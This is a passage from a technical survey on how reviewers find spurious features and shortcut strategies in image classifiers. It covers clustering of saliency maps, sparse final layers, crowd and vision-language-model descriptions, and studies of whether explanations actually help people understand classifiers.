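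The researchers ranked all the ImageNet classes by score and then checked 103 of them by hand for spurious features: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class had a suspicious feature. Among the others, the ranking was hardly better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had suspicious features. These results depend on the researchers' own view of what counts as suspicious.

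The groups they found included garbage trucks with a watermark and stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins, where the network used the mannequin's head. The "carton" class had a watermark in Latin letters as well as the Chinese one that Dreyer and colleagues later described. The "laptop" class, which had a very high score, contained many nearly identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid.

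To find the group responsible for a high score, the software leaves out one group at a time and recalculates $\tau$. The group whose removal lowers the score most contributes most to the separation. That group does not always reveal a flaw. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most, out of 32, showed good examples of the class. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the network was using as evidence for the trunks. Reviewing five maps from each of the top three groups in 20 classes means reviewing 300 maps, which takes less than two hours at 22 seconds each. The review would include the group of bare upper bodies if "swimming trunks" were among the 20 classes.

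A class can also get a low score when the classifier has a flaw that affects most or all of its images. If the classifier relied on a watermark that appeared in the same place in every image of a class, all the maps would look alike and would not separate into groups. The reviewer should therefore also look at a few random maps from each important class, which would reveal such a strategy immediately.

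### Choosing what to compare

The groups depend on whether the software compares raw images or saliency maps. Raw images tend to group by scenery and colour. When Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded a network playing the video game Breakout, the game screens fell into many small groups, but the saliency maps fell into two or three that matched phases of play. Maps are therefore a better basis than images for finding strategies, although comparing the two sets of groups can show whether a group of maps only reflects similar photographs.

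#### The same object in two places

Input maps are compared cell by cell, so the comparison is sensitive to position. Suppose each map has all its relevance, one unit, in a single cell. Two maps that use different cells are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. Moving a tag by one cell would therefore change the map as much as replacing it with an unrelated object on the other side of the image.

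This probably explains the two tag groups for horses. When the software shrinks an upright photograph and a wide one to the same square grid, it stretches them differently, so the tag covers different cells. A coarser grid reduces the problem but may merge the tag with the grass beside it. Grouping can also put different objects together, since a tag and a patch of grass in the same corner can produce nearly the same map. A reviewer therefore has to look at the photographs along with the maps, and should merge two groups that show the same object in different places.

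#### Attributions in deeper layers

Another solution is to compare relevance scores from inside the network. Deeper layers respond more to what an object is and less to its exact position. Summing each channel's relevance over all positions, as Dreyer and colleagues do, removes all information about position. This could merge the two tag groups, but it could also hide a strategy that depends on position, such as using the image border.

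No single layer works best for every class. Anders and colleagues found that the groups for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best in input maps, while those for "swimming trunks" separated best in the network's fourth layer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the choice of layer affected the quality of the groups more than any other SpRAy setting. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, a simple feature, while layers near the output usually worked best for more complex features. Delzer and Bender could find the right layer only by trial and error.

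#### Maps on a common template

Brain scans allow a more direct solution because brains have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people. They warped each scan to a standard brain template, so that the same point in two maps refers to roughly the same place in the brain. They then reduced the maps to a resolution of 2 millimetres, grouped them with SpRAy and averaged the maps in each group. These averages are much more informative than averages for photographs of ships, whose parts appear in different places in each photograph.

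The study also averaged the maps of whole test sets. For skull-stripped scans, from which software had removed everything except the brain, the relevance lay mostly along the brain's edge. Tinauer and colleagues trained other networks on black-and-white versions of the scans to test whether the networks needed the shades of grey inside the brain.

| Scans used for training and testing | Accuracy on the original dataset | Accuracy on the researchers' own scans |
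|---|---|---|
| Whole head, shades of grey | 71% | 72% |
| Skull-stripped, shades of grey | 82% | 73% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white (three versions) | 78% to 82% | 52% to 69% |

Removing the shades of grey made little difference to accuracy on the original dataset, so the shape of the brain was enough to classify the scans. Skull-stripping improved accuracy on that dataset by about ten percentage points, but almost none of this advantage remained on scans from elsewhere. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to use the artificial edge left by skull-stripping as a shortcut. The edge does carry some real information, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and so changes its outline. The average map showed which regions the network used, but the researchers needed the other experiments to judge whether using them was a problem.

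Warping also only partly corrects for brain shrinkage, which varies from region to region, so some groups may reflect anatomy more than strategy. In a second paper from 2025, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, some of the same researchers also clustered maps for another type of brain scan.

#### Comparing ranks

In a table of data, the columns already correspond from one sample to the next, but the size of the scores can make similar explanations look different. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) address this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* with a method called Global Attribution Mapping, which compares the order of the features. Consider explanations of three loan decisions, each with scores that add up to 1:

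| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Income, debt, age |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Income, debt, age |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Debt, income, age |

By ordinary distance, applicant 1 is closer to applicant 3 (0.19) than to applicant 2 (0.24). A rank-based distance adds up the squared differences in rank. It is 0 for applicants 1 and 2, because their features are in the same order, and 2 for applicants 1 and 3, because income and debt each differ by one place. Global Attribution Mapping also gives more weight to features with high scores, so reordering unimportant features has little effect.

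The method then sorts the explanations into groups, and the user chooses how many. The centre of each group is a real explanation, the one with the smallest total distance to the others in the group. The reviewer reads this explanation along with the share of samples in its group. However, ranks don't solve the problem of position in photographs. If a tag is in a different place in two photographs, different pixels get the highest ranks, and the two maps still look unrelated.

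### Reading the groups

A group's share of the class gives a first estimate of how often the classifier uses a strategy. The reviewer has to add up groups that show the same strategy, like the two tag groups, and check that a large group does not contain several strategies. Average maps help with this only if the feature is in the same place in each image, because a blurred average can mean either that the group has no common strategy or that the object's position varies.

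Maps at the centre of a group show what its members have in common, while maps at the border help a reviewer check whether there is a real boundary. In the example with six maps, A and B are firmly in one group, E and F are firmly in the other, and C and D are at the border, with entries closer to zero. C has 30% of its relevance on the tag, so a reviewer who saw only A and B would wrongly conclude that the classifier never uses the tag in that group. Three central maps and two border maps are a reasonable start.

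The share of links that run between groups shows how separate the groups are. In the example, one of the seven links runs between them. If a large share did, the division would be fairly arbitrary, and the two groups might show the same strategy to different degrees. A few links can also come from images in which the classifier uses both strategies at once, which the reviewer can check by looking at the linked pairs.

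Many studies present the groups in a t-SNE plot, which shows each map as a point in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The plot is convenient for browsing maps, but its distances are easy to misread. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the density around each point, so a tight group and a loose one can appear the same size. It also does little to preserve large distances, so groups far apart in the plot are not necessarily less alike than adjacent ones.

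The large distances in the plots could not have meant much anyway, because Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated the distance between two maps as $1/(w_{ij}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, every linked pair is 0.99 apart and every other pair is 100 apart, however different the maps are. The plots and the groups also come from the same links, so their agreement does not confirm that the groups are real.

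Delzer and Bender compared t-SNE with UMAP, a similar method. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but often split the largest one, which could make a reviewer count too many strategies. The t-SNE plots were smoother, with less clear boundaries between groups. Neither method was better overall, and the researchers recommend looking at several plots made with different settings. A division that appears in only one plot is probably an artefact.

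### Small groups and complex features

The horse and aeroplane results show that SpRAy can find hidden strategies, but not how often it misses them. Delzer and Bender tested this on datasets in which they knew the spurious feature of every image. They were mainly interested in methods for repairing classifiers. Many of these methods require knowing which images contain the feature, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify those images.

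Four of the five tasks had 1,000 images each, divided equally between two classes. In the symmetric version of a task, 98% of one class had the spurious feature and 98% of the other did not. In each class, the remaining ten images (1% of the dataset) formed a minority group in which the usual link between feature and label was reversed. The asymmetric version had only one minority group. The fifth task, on ovarian follicles, used a medical dataset with larger minority groups.

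Delzer and Bender trained a neural network on each dataset, applied SpRAy to each class and compared the resulting groups with the true ones. In the table, accuracy is the share of images in a SpRAy group that belonged in that group.

| Task and version | Spurious feature | Size of SpRAy's minority groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
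| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable groups | – |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable groups | – |
| Breast cancer, symmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 11 (one class only) | 73% |
| Breast cancer, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 11 | 82% |
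| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

(The paper's text gives the symmetric version of the smiling task as the one that failed, but its tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

The accuracy of 20% means that only six of the 30 images in the group belonged there. Those six were more than half of the ten true members, so true members were still far more concentrated in the group than in the class as a whole, where they made up 2%. The grouping could help a reviewer looking for exceptions, who would otherwise have to review about 149 random maps for a 95% chance of seeing one. It is much less useful for repairing a classifier, because four out of five labels in the group are wrong.

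Delzer and Bender attribute the failures mainly to the complexity of the features and the small size of the minority groups. Ten images may differ too much from one another to produce a consistent pattern that also sets them apart from the other 490. The watermark made this harder because it appeared in every image and varied only in opacity, whereas the original source tag was either present or absent. Gender is more complex still, since a network has to infer it from many features, such as hair, make-up and chin shape.

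The network's weaker reliance on gender may also explain the result with blond hair. Its errors on the minority groups show that it relied on gender less than other networks relied on simpler features. On the symmetric version, accuracy on its worst group was 38%, compared with 2% for the squares. SpRAy can only group maps by strategies the network uses, so a weak or occasional reliance on gender might not produce a separate group even with more images.

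SpRAy also found groups that Delzer and Bender were not looking for. Some of the breast cancer images had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric dataset these all belonged to the healthy class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar and missed the colour cast. For blond hair, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they wanted groups based on the planned feature. The results might still be useful to a reviewer, since the network may have been using the bar or the background, but the study did not test this.

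Even the successful results took a lot of manual work. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead drew the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. The quality of the groups depended on whether the maps within a group were consistent and differed from those in other groups, so clear-looking maps did not guarantee good groups.

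The study tested SpRAy on a harder task than most reviewers face. In the symmetric datasets, 98% of a class had the same value of the spurious feature, so a reviewer who wanted to know whether the network used a watermark would probably find out from a handful of random maps. SpRAy had to identify the few exceptions. The only broadly applicable alternative Delzer and Bender know of is labelling the images by hand, which would take about three hours for a class of 500 at 22 seconds per image.

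## Reviewing internal features or machine-written descriptions instead of single samples

Just before its final layer, a neural network reduces each image to a fixed-length list of numbers, called internal features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. A reviewer can often work out what a feature represents from a few images, as with the channels in Dreyer and colleagues' method, so the work grows with the number of features rather than the number of samples.

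Reviewing features instead of samples saves less work than it first appears to, because the final layer gives every feature a separate weight for every class. With 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 has about two million of these weights, more than the 1.2 million training images. The reviewer therefore needs either a network that uses fewer features per class or a way to choose the features that matter.

### Refitting the last layer with few weights

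Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the trained network up to its internal features and replace only the final layer. They fit the new layer with a method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, for features $x_i$ and a numerical target $y_i$, it looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{T}\beta+\beta_0-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|\right]$$

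The first part is the prediction error. In the second part, the sum of absolute weights pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, and the sum of squares makes similar features enter the model together. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The software fits a layer for each of several values of $\lambda$, and the researchers chose the layer with the fewest nonzero weights among those whose accuracy on held-out images was at most 5% below the best.

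On ImageNet, a layer with 20 to 30 features per class was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original layer. On a smaller task with ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

Reviewing only the heaviest features of the original layer gives a poor picture of the network, although it would be simpler than refitting the layer. The original ImageNet network was 58.5% accurate with only its ten heaviest features per class and still 55.2% accurate without them. The refitted network was 69.8% accurate with only its ten heaviest features per class and 10.8% accurate without them, so those features account for most of its accuracy.

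People could also use the features to predict the refitted network's behaviour. Crowd workers saw five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three images the network would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for a refitted network and 36% of the time for one with an ordinary final layer. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The refitted network is a different classifier, so its flaws may not be those of the original. Wong and colleagues checked this for a program that detects toxic comments. In the refitted version, words for religions and other identities counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment changed the prediction to "non-toxic" 74% of the time in the refitted version and 62% of the time in the original. The original therefore shared this flaw, but it was much easier to see in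 the refitted version.

To find spurious features in ImageNet classifiers, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of classes that shared an important feature. Workers saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most. They said whether all six shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Using two classes helps isolate the pattern, because three photographs of the same kind of bird share many things besides what the feature responds to. Five workers did each task for $0.07. If each worker received that amount, the total was about $350 per network.

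Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the refitted network than for the original. In each study, workers saw at most 6,000 images, about 0.5% of the training set, but these covered only a sample of the shared features. Reviewing all 20 to 30 features for each of 1,000 classes would take 20,000 to 30,000 judgements, even with one person per feature.

### Two reviews of ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021) reviewed five features per class in *Salient ImageNet*. They used a robust network, trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the features of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. They ranked the features for each class by multiplying each feature's average activation on images predicted as that class by its weight for the class.

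For each feature, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, saliency maps for the feature, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. A feature counted as spurious if most of the workers placed it in the background or on a separate object. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) later extended the review from 232 classes to all 1,000.

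Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that the features with the highest average contribution often show much the same images. For hummingbirds, the top five features did not include the bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs. Ranking by average can miss a feature like this. Suppose one feature adds 3 to every image's score, while another adds 10 for 15% of the images and nothing for the rest. The second feature ranks lower because its average is 1.5 rather than 3, even though its variance is 12.75 and the first feature's is zero.

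Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for variation within a class, using principal component analysis. They multiply each feature by its weight for the class, subtract the class average, and find combinations of features that vary together. The score of class $k$ then splits into a constant and one contribution $\alpha_l$ from each component:

$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

The components are orthogonal, so they tend to pick out different groups of images. But like SpRAy, the method can miss a flaw that affects every image of a class equally, because the flaw's contribution becomes part of the constant.

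For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software alters a plain grey image to make the component as strong as possible. It keeps the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class. The reviewer sees each generated image with five training images and their saliency maps. A component is spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently show the same thing, and the saliency maps highlight it.

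| Review | Classes | Features or components | Training images per class | Judgements | Spurious features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 1,160 | 25 | 5,800 | 160 in 93 classes |
| Singla and colleagues, including the first 232 classes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 630 in 357 classes |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 10,337 | 322 in 233 classes |

An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so these reviews showed people 2% to 4% of them. One machine-learning researcher made the 10,000 judgements for the third review in about 13 hours, at 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the 337 components the researcher had marked. Reviewing every training image at 22 seconds each would take 7,000 hours. Much of the time saved came from speed, since the researcher spent less than a second per image. At the researcher's pace, the whole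 training set would take about 300 hours, so showing fewer images reduced the work by a factor of about 24.

Neuhaus and colleagues used stricter criteria than Singla and Feizi because they wanted only features that can trigger a prediction without the object, so the numbers of spurious features do not show which review was better. Both totals are also incomplete. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, which suggests that looking beyond the fifth would reveal others.

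### What a few top images can hide

One internal feature may respond to several things, or mean different things for different classes. Singla and colleagues found a feature, probably for mountains, that was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but a legitimate part of "volcano" and "valley". A reviewer must therefore judge each feature separately for each class, as all three ImageNet reviews did. Showing images from only one class also makes unrelated things less likely to appear together. An advantage of Wong and colleagues' two-class design is that workers who see no common pattern have reason to suspect that the feature responds to more than one thing.

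The images that activate a feature most may also be unlike those that activate it moderately. To test this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in a class with the highest activations and compared the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said that the maps marked the same thing. The later study extended the test to the top 260 images, about a fifth of a class. The maps still marked the same thing for 96% of the legitimate features, but for only 87% of the spurious ones. About one spurious label in eight is therefore unreliable beyond the strongest images, and neither test covered the other four fifths of the class. Adding two or three images with moderate activations to each set would let a reviewer notice the problem with little extra work.

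The ImageNet reviews examined robust networks, which few people use in practice. To see whether the features mattered to an ordinary ResNet-50, Singla and Feizi added noise to the image regions the maps marked. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

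Neuhaus and colleagues instead collected real photographs that showed a spurious feature but not the object, 75 for each of 100 features. Ordinary classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeders. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong, so the collection shows that such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

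Some strategies are hard to find this way. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not work for features without a specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. Delzer and Bender had the same difficulty when they grouped saliency maps.

### Asking a crowd to name what the maps show

Reviewers can also save time by having other people describe the saliency maps in words first. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, asked crowd workers to draw a box around each highlighted area and name the object and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Software merged synonyms and built a table with one row per image and one column per concept. The developer could then query the table for, say, images with an orange stripe and a light but no visible chassis.

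The software measures how strongly a concept goes with a predicted class by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. With two classes, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of maps in the first class with and without the concept, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for the second. Then

$$V=\frac{|ad-bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose the maps mark a flashing light in 90 of 150 ambulances and 15 of 150 vans. $V$ is then 0.52, a fairly strong association.

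Balayn and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with deliberate flaws. In one dataset, photographs of men showed a date and time, while photographs of women showed only a date. The concepts "hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a $V$ of 0.93. In tasks with two or three classes, 300 annotated maps were enough to find nearly all concepts with a $V$ above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4.

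Rare strategies are harder to detect this way. If the maps marked a source tag in three of 150 horses and in none of 150 cars, $V$ would be 0.10, and the chi-square test that the method uses to remove chance associations would discard the tag. A person reviewing the same 300 maps might well notice it.

The method also takes more work in total. Three workers annotated each set of ten images and each needed 28 minutes on average, so 300 maps took about 42 hours of crowd time. A developer could look at them in less than two hours, but the annotation produces a table that the developer can query again whenever a new suspicion comes up. Annotating 100 maps for each of 1,000 classes would take about 14,000 hours, which makes the method impractical for a dataset like ImageNet.

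Crowd workers' concepts matched those of trained annotators only moderately, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.61 at the finest level of detail. Much of the disagreement was over wording, such as the crowd writing "oyster" or "shrimp" where the trained annotators wrote "shellfish". The crowd found the main flaws but missed a few small background items, such as lemons.

### Descriptions written by a model

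Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can now do much of this work. *SPELUNKA* (2026) builds a similar table automatically. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the caption. The software then looks for unexpected associations between these extracted items and a vision-language model's output. Because the captions describe whole images rather than saliency maps, the table can include things that the model under review did not use. Captions can also leave out slight differences in colour, such as the colour cast in Delzer and Bender's breast cancer images.

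*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes software that divides the highlighted area of a saliency map into segments and shows them to a vision-language model, along with the image, the correct label and an expert's short description of the class. The model decides whether each segment is relevant to the class. In one test, a classifier for knee X-rays had learned to use the letter tags that hospitals put on the images.

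| Vision-language model | Accuracy on the knee X-rays |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of segments the model labeled spurious that contained part of a tag. It does not count tags the model missed. In a separate study, 18 people with data science backgrounds agreed with GPT-4o's choice of segments 88% of the time.

The researchers also reduced the number of maps by choosing the images on which the classifier was most confident, since they expected shortcuts to be easy to learn and to produce confident predictions. Of these images, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones. People still have to write the class descriptions, which can be difficult when experts recognise a condition by intuition.

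Other systems test the classifier as well as describing it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools for generating and editing images and for running the classifier on them. The agent proposes an attribute the classifier may rely on and tests it on edited images. It then generates new images with and without the attribute. If the classifier's scores do not differ as expected, the agent revises its explanation and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds. It found, for instance, that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

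To test how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known flaws. A language model compared the explanations with the true flaws and preferred the agent's to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ten additional classifiers each relied on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four cases out of five when the classifier needed both at once, but in only one case out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. This is a serious weakness for understanding classifiers with several decision strategies, because either attribute is usually enough for them.

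*UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities and found that one classifier recognised daisies by the vegetation behind them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) combines the review of internal features with machine-written descriptions. It changes one feature of an image generator at a time, and a vision-language model labels each visible change as relevant or spurious.

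### Plausible but wrong descriptions

A vision-language model has learned that ambulances have flashing lights, so it may mention them even if the classifier used the road. Li and colleagues acknowledge that prior associations can bias their agent. The agent did worse on classifiers with unusual flaws, such as one that recognised aprons better on men.

Asking people whether the descriptions sound right does not solve this problem. In *ConEx* (2026), people rated automatically extracted concepts for ten ImageNet classes 8.5 out of 10 for how well they matched the class. But a list of what ambulances normally look like would also score well, whatever features the classifier used. A better test is to change the image and run the classifier again, as the agent does. For descriptions of saliency maps, a simple check is to give the model that writes them the same photograph with a map from another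 image. If the description stays the same, the model is describing the photograph and not the map.

Models can also miss obvious visual differences. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), GPT-4o scored only 46% at finding the item that differed in colour, size or orientation. The knee results suggest that newer models are better, but accuracy still depends on the question. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, a vision-language model and a human annotator agreed on 81% to 99.7% of images for questions about colour and negation, 72% for counting, and 63% for whether a reflection had disappeared.

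### How many descriptions to check

A person should check every description that reports a spurious feature, because there are usually few of them and each may lead to a lot of repair work. This catches false alarms but not flaws that the model mislabelled as legitimate. To find those, the reviewer can check a random sample of the items labelled legitimate and apply the formula for random review. If a sample of 59 contains no mistakes, the error rate among all items with that label is probably below 5%. If a sample of 299 contains none, the rate is probably below 1%. Each kind of question needs its own sample, since a model that is reliable on colour may not be on reflections. The reviewer should also write down an answer before reading the model's, because a fluent description is easy to agree with.

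If the sample does contain mistakes, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. With 13 mistakes in 100 descriptions, the true rate could be from about 7% to 21%. Any rate in that range is too high for a search for rare flaws, so the reviewer should use a better model or judge that kind of item by hand.

Suppose a model had labeled 322 of the 10,000 components in the review by Neuhaus and colleagues as spurious. At the original reviewer's pace, a person could check these and 299 of the others in about 47 minutes, instead of taking 13 hours to check all 10,000. Even if all 299 labels were correct, the model could still have missed nearly 100 spurious components.

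## Whether reviewers understand the classifier after seeing the maps

A reviewer can look at every map a selection method picks and still misjudge the classifier. The number of maps needed therefore depends on what people learn from them, which only experiments with people can measure. These experiments have had mixed results, and very few varied the number of maps.

### What counts as understanding

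The clearest test of understanding is what a person can do after the review. Researchers have asked people to predict the classifier's output on new samples, choose the better of two classifiers, name a spurious feature, or work out how the classifier would respond to a changed input.

Colin and colleagues turned the first task into a score. Participants study $K$ examples, each with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map, and then predict the output for new images. The score compares them with people who studied the same examples without maps:

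$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\Pr\left[\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\right]}{\Pr\left[\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\right]}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the answer of a person who studied maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the answer of a person who did not. A score of 1.2 means people with maps made 20% more correct predictions than people without them.

People predict the classifier's outputs on new images without maps, because a map can reveal the output. If a method marked the left side of the image for one class and the right side for the other, people could predict every output without learning how the classifier works. The new images also have to include many that the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise a person can do well by naming the animal in the photograph and assuming the classifier is correct.

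Prediction tests on randomly drawn images are poor at detecting whether a reviewer has missed a rare strategy. A reviewer who knows everything about a classifier except a strategy it uses on 1% of samples loses at most one percentage point. To find out whether reviewers have noticed a rare flaw, researchers have to ask them to name it or test them on images where it changes the prediction.

### Why confidence and satisfaction are poor substitutes

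Asking people whether they found the maps helpful is much easier than testing whether they understand the classifier, but their answers can hide real differences. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of map in a study of 166 participants, mostly graduates in information or communication technology. One group saw LIME maps, and another saw Grad-CAM maps, which mark the broad regions that most support the predicted class. The third saw guided backpropagation maps, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network and tends to trace the edges of objects.

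For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps. They estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

| Kind of map | Average error in the accuracy estimate | Wrong judgements about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

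The Grad-CAM group's accuracy estimates were significantly better than those of both other groups, but the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust, so the difference would not have been detected with a questionnaire alone. The difference was small, however, and because every group saw maps, the experiment cannot show whether any of the maps were better than no map.

Many studies still rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate 60 pairs of images and maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings do not measure whether the students could have predicted the next decision.

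Other recent experiments test whether people can read a single map. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a map and a partly masked photograph and chose the object from a list. Reviewers need maps they can read, but they can recognise a horse in a masked photograph without learning when the classifier will predict "horse".

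*AtomEx* (2026) compares how often each person correctly predicts a classifier's answers with how confident that person feels. It replaces maps with a scorecard, a global explanation that gives points for coloured groups of image parts. In the scorecard for a beagle detector, the red group is worth 5 points and each of four other groups is worth 2, and the classifier answers "yes" at 6 points or more. A "yes" therefore requires either the red group and one other, or three of the others. Participants study the scorecard and six solved examples without knowing the category, then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs.

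### Naming a spurious feature

In the wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the 27 students first saw the ten predictions without explanations. The classifier was right on eight, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
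| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Only two students failed to mention the snow, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had noticed it. Even in this simple case, whether a student trusted the classifier does not show whether they understood it.

Ten maps would probably help reviewers less in an ordinary review than they did in this experiment. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Snow also fills a large part of a photograph and is easy to recognise. The same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the images again without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from having more time to think.

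People did much worse when they had to judge which of two features mattered more. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. In one version of the data the caption always named the right class, and in another it was a random word. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions, and if accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the photograph.

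Fifty crowd workers each completed six tasks. In each task, they saw four images with saliency maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. With the maps, they answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With cabs, for example, the network trained with correct captions relied more on the photograph, but workers thought the caption was more important. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

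Four images per task is a small sample, but more of the same maps might only have made the workers more confident in a wrong answer. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led to the right answer, the other did not, so a larger sample would not have solved the problem of which map to use.

#### Features the reviewer does not suspect

In a real review, nobody tells the reviewer to compare the photograph with the caption. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a feature they do not already suspect. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned to use the feature, they calculated a spurious score:

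$$SC=\Pr_{x:\,f(x)\ne j}\left[f(x^{+})=j\right]$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the feature in training, and $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the feature added. The score is the probability that adding the feature changes the prediction from another class to $j$. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three features and all classes were below 0.1.

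They then compared the two networks' maps on images without the feature. If these maps look alike, a reviewer who has only such images cannot tell from the maps that anything is wrong. None of the methods they tested could reliably distinguish the networks from these maps. There were also false alarms, in which maps marked the added feature even though the network was not using it.

In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw saliency maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. Without the warning, none of the explanations effectively helped them detect the spurious features. With the warning, only TCAV was effective, and only for visible features. TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had introduced,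 measures how often moving a network's internal representation towards a concept raises the score for a class. The user has to supply example images of the concept, so TCAV can only test features that someone has already thought of.

These results need not contradict the wolf and husky experiment. Students who knew about spurious correlations could easily suspect snow. The recognition probability $q$ is low for a background blur because the blur is harder to see, and a map that marks the background does not show that the classifier relies on the blur.

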